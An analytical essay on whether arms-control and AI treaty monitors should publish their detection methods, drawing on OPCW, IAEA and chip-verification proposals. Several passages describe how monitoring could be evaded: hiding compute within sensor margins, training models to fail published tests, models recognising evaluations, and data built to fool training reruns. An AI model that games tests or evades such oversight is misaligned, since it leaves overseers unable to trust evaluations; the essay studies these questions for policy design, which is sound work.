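Governments may classify the information they submit to the OPCW, and the classification determines how strictly the organisation must protect it, according to an OPCW handbook (2008). The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires that a government receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential material about its territory. The organisation considers employees' record of protecting secrets when it evaluates their work. A special commission settles disputes over breaches,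 according to the OPCW's *Recommendations for Procedures to Be Followed in Case of Breaches* (2019).

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to consider the host's proposals for protecting equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention also sets out a procedure called managed access for challenge inspections, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether banned or controlled chemicals are present.

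A cheating government could hide evidence under one of the covers. Any government that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is complying, but inspectors may have to accept weaker evidence. Challenge inspections are also largely untested, since no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

### Yes or no, without the measurement

An information barrier goes further than the limit on chemical samples by building the limit into the instrument. The idea comes mainly from work on dismantling nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the warhead's radiation would reveal details of its design. The detector therefore sits inside a closed unit with a simple computer, which checks the measurement against agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The unit then shows a green or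 red light and erases the measurement.

Both sides have to trust the unit. The host worries that it might store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical units from simple parts and let the inspector pick some at random to use and others to take apart. This works only if both sides know the design, so keeping the method secret would make the check useless.

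Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the inspector can keep changing the question. An inspector who raises or lowers the minimum mass after each answer could narrow the true figure to about a thousandth of the original range in ten measurements. The parties therefore need to fix the limits beforehand.

The United States and the Soviet Union used something similar under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a sensor for a Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

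### Intelligence that governments will not publish

After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, the IAEA began to rely more on information from outsiders. Most of it was open-source, but some came from governments' intelligence services (Hibbs 2012, *Intel Inside*). *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) explains that inspectors and intelligence services need each other because intelligence services are better at finding the first sign of a secret site, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go there and check.

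The agency then has to decide whether the intelligence is genuine. Hibbs notes that a government may degrade a photograph before handing it over, which makes the photograph harder to authenticate. In 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work. In 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, judged that intelligence about Iranian weapons work was authentic and published the findings.

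Russian diplomats objected that the IAEA's inspections were becoming "intelligence-driven". A year later someone leaked a graph of nuclear yield calculations, supposedly Iranian, to the Associated Press, which attributed the leak to officials from a country critical of Iran's programme. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already examined the graph. Iran's ambassador argued that Western countries wanted to use the inspections to learn weaker states' security secrets. A paper quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* found no established process for showing such intelligence to the accused state, which may therefore have no fair chance to answer. The paper recommended borrowing from the procedures of the OPCW and the CTBTO.

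*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) nevertheless argues that international bodies should be better at keeping secrets. A government that catches another cheating may stay silent because the proof would reveal how it found out. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an internal CIA memo warned that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls the harm from such changes in behaviour "adaptation costs". Removing the sensitive details before publication does not solve the problem, because what remains may look like an accusation without evidence.

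One proposal is for the international body to act as a "bank vault" for intelligence. A government that accuses another of a violation would give the body its intelligence in confidence. The body would compare it with other evidence and publish only its conclusion, so other governments would have to trust the body's judgement instead of the accuser's.

Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

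The timing makes the cause hard to isolate. Carnegie and Carson themselves say the end of the Cold War made the agency's reforms possible, and it could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence or less interested in building weapons. The discovery of Iraq's programme gave governments another reason to share intelligence.

A system for receiving secret intelligence also gives influence to the governments that supply it. They choose what to hand over, and Carnegie and Carson expect them to report on rivals and protect their friends. An agency could therefore handle every document it receives fairly and still investigate one side more than the other. Such systems are not completely secure either. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members assumed a few countries could hack into some of its systems. The official still thought the protection was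 worthwhile because it kept most other countries out.

The argument applies mainly to methods that the watched party does not know about and could evade if it did. Carnegie and Carson accept that disclosing other methods does little harm. Smugglers already knew that anyone could buy AIS tracks, so hiding the tracks in a vault would have protected little. A vault would have been more useful to the unnamed government that knew about the Shundlli's oil deliveries even though none of the receiving ships was transmitting.

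### Inspections that reveal too much

Carnegie and Carson focus on protecting the country that supplies the evidence, while Coe and Vaynman focus on the country under inspection, which may refuse a deal because inspectors would learn things that could help an enemy attack it.

In one model of arms control, one state could secretly build weapons and another wants to prevent it. Inspections must be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but not so intrusive that the inspecting state would do better to attack using what it learns. If deterring cheating requires more intrusion than that limit allows, no agreement is possible.

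An example with invented numbers shows how the limits work. Suppose a secret programme costs 1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success in a given period, and success is worth 50. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If a cheater who is exposed would lose an agreement worth 10, the chance of exposure must be at least 40 per cent to deter cheating. A successful programme becomes visible without inspection, which provides 10 percentage points. Inspectors must provide the other 30 by detecting programmes that have not yet succeeded. Those make up nine cases in ten, so inspectors need a one-in-three chance of detecting such a programme. If any inspection with more than a one-in-four chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, the two sides cannot agree.

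In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

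Coe and Vaynman find the same problem between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limits on armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

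The theory could be circular if historians judged how dangerous inspections were only by whether talks failed. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by using records of what officials feared at the time, but those fears were sometimes exaggerated. Soviet leaders came to believe that their military was resisting missile inspections mostly to hide its own incompetence, so the risk of exposing secrets was not the only obstacle.

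Domestic politics may matter more than the 2019 article allows. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. A neutral inspectorate could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a country had complied. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle, but each side would have to trust that the inspectors were impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated them.

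Iran no longer trusts the IAEA in this way. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again after 28 February 2026 (Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*). In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it remained under threat of attack. The agency reported this to member states in a confidential document, which the Associated Press saw the same day (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). Two days later an Iranian spokesman complained that such reports repeatedly leaked to Western media (Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026)).

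Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation went further and accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies. The leaks to the press do not prove this, and the main sites had been publicly known for years. But an attacker would gain far more from inspectors' records of where Iran stored its enriched uranium than from the published list of inspection techniques.

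## Should AI treaty monitors publish their detection methods?

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so there are no treaty monitors. The existing arrangements are voluntary. In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since let six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, work in its offices with access close to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make them remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to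 Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying or enforcing an international AI agreement. Four of them limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest would allow a thousand times more.

The limit determines how small a violation the monitors must find. Researchers often measure AI hardware in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the strictest limit in a month and 10,000 would reach it in three days. Reaching the loosest limit would take 10,000 chips about eight years.

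### From chip records to six layers

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out an early and influential scheme for verifying how AI models are trained. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep enough information to prove to an inspector how training had produced them. The inspector could start from one saved copy, rerun the next stretch of training and check that the result matched. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could collect a large number outside the system. The plan left consumer computers alone and kept developers' models and data private.

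Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that monitors have to check that developers used their declared chips as they said, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. The paper draws on earlier work and 18 expert interviews to describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle make both checks on its own.

Three of the layers are technical. Security features inside a chip could log what it does. Network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, could show whether a data centre is doing the declared work. Inspectors could use power meters and similar sensors to estimate total computing, which they would compare with the declared total. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and governments' own intelligence services.

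Most of this scheme is still a plan, and some of the equipment does not exist. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. The scheme uses satellite images and open-source information, which exposed most of the North Korean tankers, only as supplements.

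A treaty might also restrict research, because better algorithms can achieve the same result with less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a rule. Some of the restricted research would not need a large data centre, so outside observers would have little to look for.

### What a data centre shows from outside

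Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. They separate three tasks: stopping violations in monitored data centres, keeping new chips from leaving the monitoring system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less hardware.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes almost all advanced processors, and only one company, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and compare the total with a registry of owners.

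Existing chips are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, but it has matched only about 15 per cent to specific buildings. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to known companies too, but about a million could still be unaccounted for.

Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A centre with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence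 agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines. The records also come from the utility, so a government that intends to cheat may control the records.

### Which methods survive disclosure

Publishing a detection method does little harm if the method remains hard to cheat even for someone who understands it. AIS was easy to cheat because a crew could falsify its signal in seconds. Some of the proposed AI checks also rely on self-reported signals, from chips in the monitored party's own buildings, but their designers hope to make these signals much harder to fake.

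Monitors can publish how a location check works without weakening it, as long as the chip's secret key stays inside the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that can be answered only with that key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, it must have come from less than 150 kilometres away. The owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher, too, should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

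Monitors cannot keep some of their equipment secret. A network tap sits among a country's most valuable machines, and no government would install one without examining it for hidden transmitters. Baker and colleagues therefore propose taps that both sides have vetted and want chip security features to use open designs.

Model tests are at the other extreme. Evaluators give a model tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer who has the tasks can train the model to fail or refuse them without making it safer in other situations. Keeping the tasks secret may not be enough, because some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engine software similarly detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test.

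The table ranks the methods from least to most damaged by disclosure. The ranking is based on how each method works, and no one has tested it.

| Method | What the watched party gains by knowing it | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry checked against factory counts | Very little | Owners' commercial data |
| Location checks | Very little | The key inside each chip |
| Network taps and rerun training | Little, unless the design has a flaw | Which stretches inspectors will rerun |
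| Satellite images | Little for a large site, more for a small one | Which sites analysts suspect |
| Power data | Some, especially the margin of error | Which customers look suspicious |
| On-site inspection | Some, mainly time to prepare | Dates and choice of rooms |
| Whistleblowers | Little from the programme, a great deal from a name | Who they are |
| Model tests | A great deal | The questions |
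| National intelligence | Possibly enough to defeat it | Sources and access |

For every method above whistleblowers in the table, a monitor can publish how the method works and keep a short list of details secret. The monitor can change most of those details if they leak, so losing one does not ruin the method. An exposed whistleblower or cable tap is harder to replace.

### Errors, accusations and trust

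Ajeya Cotra of METR makes the broadest case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science of keeping advanced AI under human control is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Outside scientists can find mistakes only if they can see the evidence, and they gain much less than company employees from fast development. Openness also lets them tell whether an evaluator is competent or merely friendly to the company. Cotra is writing about evidence of risk, but the argument applies equally to a monitor's sensors.

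Publishing a flaw in a detection method can also inform cheats. How much that matters depends on whether the monitor can fix the flaw. Engineers can repair a network tap, and a government with good engineers might have found the flaw anyway, so the monitor is better off hearing about it early. But if satellites cannot distinguish a small data centre from an ordinary office, a paper explaining why could help a cheat without helping the monitor fix the problem.

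An accused government needs to know the detection method to answer the accusation. Suppose monitors report an undeclared data centre because a building draws 10 megawatts day and night. If the owner is mining cryptocurrency, the government can show inspectors the machines, but only if it knows which building the monitors suspect and why. Telling only the accused government would carry the same risk as showing India the picture of Pokhran, because the government could learn what to hide. But the owner of a large data centre could do less with such a warning, because the building and its power supply will still be there when the inspectors arrive.

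Few smaller states could take apart an AI chip or run their own satellites, so a published method is of limited use to them unless they can also get the data and hire someone to check it. They may reasonably care more about who the inspectors are than about how they work. Most readers of the UN Panel of Experts' reports never checked its ship tracks, and the panel was more convincing than its successor partly because Chinese and Russian experts had signed its findings.

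Secrets may also leak. Hackers had read about the Panel's investigations and working methods well before it published its first tanker cases. If a capable government can steal a monitor's methods, secrecy mostly hides them from scientists who might improve them. But theft takes effort, and the thief cannot be sure that the stolen information is complete or up to date. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to keep few methods secret and change them often, but a weaker reason to publish them all.

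### What a cheat could do with the details

Some adaptations take very little time or effort in software. The Subblic's operators spent months giving their tanker a new identity, whereas a developer might need only days to retrain a model on a published test. Confidentiality is clearly better for model tests, although evaluators can still publish what kinds of ability they test for, how they score answers, and questions they no longer use.

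Protecting people can require more secrecy than protecting equipment. If only a dozen engineers knew about a hidden training run, a detailed accusation might reveal which of them had talked. Baker and colleagues recommend that whistleblowers report privately and on a narrow range of subjects. A monitor could use such a report to choose a building to inspect, then publish what the inspectors found without mentioning the tip, though this works only if they find something.

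Companies also have secrets to protect. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious users and some, such as details about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Treaty inspections raise a greater concern, because the inspectors' equipment might expose the model itself to theft. But this is a reason to restrict the data that inspectors collect, since a company can keep its weights and training methods secret even if the way the sensors work is public.

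The hardest question is which thresholds to publish. The legal limit has to be public, since nobody can obey a secret rule. Some developers will stay just below it, which is lawful, and if that is still dangerous, the limit is too high. But publishing the smallest violation that monitors can detect could make cheating safer. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that monitors can find data centres down to 1,000 chips or only down to 10,000. It would then expect a 50 per cent chance of being caught if it built a secret one with 5,000 chips. If the monitors announced that their limit was 10,000, that chance would fall to almost zero.

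Margins of error raise the same issue. If sensors can measure the work of a 100,000-chip data centre only to within 5 per cent, an operator who knows this could conceal the work of nearly 5,000 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips would reach the strictest proposed limit in about six days. Hiding the margin offers little protection, because the operator can probably estimate it by experimenting on the data centre. Adding a second, independent method helps more, because two methods that each miss half of all violations for unrelated reasons would together miss a quarter.

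Researchers outside government have already published estimates of what satellites can detect, so a monitor would gain little by hiding this. It would gain more by hiding what intelligence agencies can add, because outsiders cannot work that out.

### METR and the missing examples

In two recent cases, readers got a conclusion without all of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers had the company's internal report, which included examples Anthropic had left out of the public version.

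METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which no one could have discovered from the public report alone. The case supports confidential access as much as it supports publication, because METR found the problem without publishing the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

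Anthropic did redact the next report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

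The gap between the public and private versions mattered here too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with all of this, but it did not tell readers how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

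Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI development. SE Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is socially too close to the AI companies and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A treaty could make access a legal right, but it would not guarantee that inspectors are independent, which matters more when they keep their evidence secret than when they publish it.

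### Flaws announced without the method

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms in the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

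Anthropic had been much more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the details could do little harm. In December, silence gave people time to replace the vulnerable cryptography with newer standards without the weakness. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

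But the partial announcement caused confusion. On 2 December, three American agencies had reported the discoveries and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency, issued a notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The conflicting assessments unsettled markets, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). Even after the joint statement, bitcoin owners could not tell whether the mathematics protecting their money was affected.

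The public also had no way to check the claim. Britain's cybersecurity agency was able to check it after a briefing from the United States, and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. An ally's confirmation adds some credibility, but a rival government would probably want its own experts to examine the discovery.

A treaty monitor that found a blind spot in its own sensors would similarly have good reason to tell member states that a problem existed, withhold the details while engineers worked on it, and publish them afterwards. Its position would be harder, though, because it may lack the ready replacement that internet companies had. Other people may also find the blind spot before engineers fix it, just as the two companies found their weaknesses independently.

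### Between full publication and secrecy

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already combine public methods with choices that the inspected party cannot predict. The same arrangement would suit the training records that Shavit proposed. If a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the stretches in a record, an inspector who reruns 300 stretches chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch. As with the sealed nuclear containers, the developer must be unable to predict the choice, so it must hand over the whole record before the inspector chooses. The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false stretch, but Baker and colleagues list data and code designed to fool reruns among the unsolved problems.

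Delayed release works best for secrets that expire. Test questions no longer need to be secret once evaluators stop using them, and a flaw is safe to describe once every monitor has the fix. Delay is a poor way to protect a method that the monitor will keep using for years, such as a source inside a government.

The delay should also apply only to the public. Member states need to hear about a suspected violation quickly, because they may have little time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes work, the less time it needs to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the others have to notice and react. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last 18.9 months. A monitor that reported every six months, as the Panel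 did, would produce only three reports in that time.

Monitors could also show confidential methods to experts from rival states and let them say publicly whether the methods are sound. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the verification authority could be a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries, so it might already employ such experts. The Panel's mixed membership gave its findings weight but also let Russia and China keep some violations out of them. To avoid that, the rules could let each expert publish a dissent without giving anyone a veto.

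The other danger is that an expert tells his own government how to avoid detection. A blind trial would reduce this danger. The monitor would receive a list of buildings, including some that both sides know are data centres, and would report which ones its method identified. The rival experts could count the hits and misses without learning how the method worked. Such a trial suits a sensor or a computer program, but it would not measure the reliability of a human source, for whom there may be no second case to test.

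A monitor that withholds information can follow METR's practice of saying so and stating whether its conclusion depends on what it withheld. A government reading an accusation would then know whether the published evidence was enough to support it. This practice has almost no downside, but the Panel followed it only in part, when it labelled pictures as coming from an unnamed member state.

### Where ships are a poor guide

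Unlike smugglers, parties to an AI treaty would have agreed to be monitored. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their long-range nuclear weapons. START barred each side from using concealment to hamper the other's satellites. An AI treaty could include a similar rule and, as Baker and colleagues note, could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. A tanker in Chinese waters could stop broadcasting its position at little risk, but inspectors would visit a data centre whose sensors stopped reporting.

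A government can consent to inspections of its declared sites while hiding others, as Iraq did before 1991, and countries outside the treaty would have no obligation to admit inspectors. For hidden sites, the monitors would be in much the same position as the Panel.

A bigger difference is that tankers could move to new waters within a day, while a large data centre depends on its power supply and cooling equipment, so its owner can't quickly move it when a report comes out. Publishing satellite methods therefore harms the monitoring of large data centres less than publishing patrol areas harmed the monitoring of tankers. This advantage is smaller for smaller sites, and the chips themselves can be moved by lorry.

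Software changes much faster than ships. Measuring a tanker's hull worked as well in 2023 as it had in 2018. In AI, better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, a violation that needed 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years, and monitors might no longer be able to find the building in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten add that developers are learning to spread training across scattered or ordinary hardware. A published method could become obsolete even if no cheat read about it, and monitors would need outside researchers to tell them when that had happened.

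A single missed violation could also do more harm under an AI treaty. A monitor that missed half of the tankers could still make fuel more expensive for North Korea, but one undetected training run might produce a model that the treaty forbids, and whoever trained it could copy it within hours.
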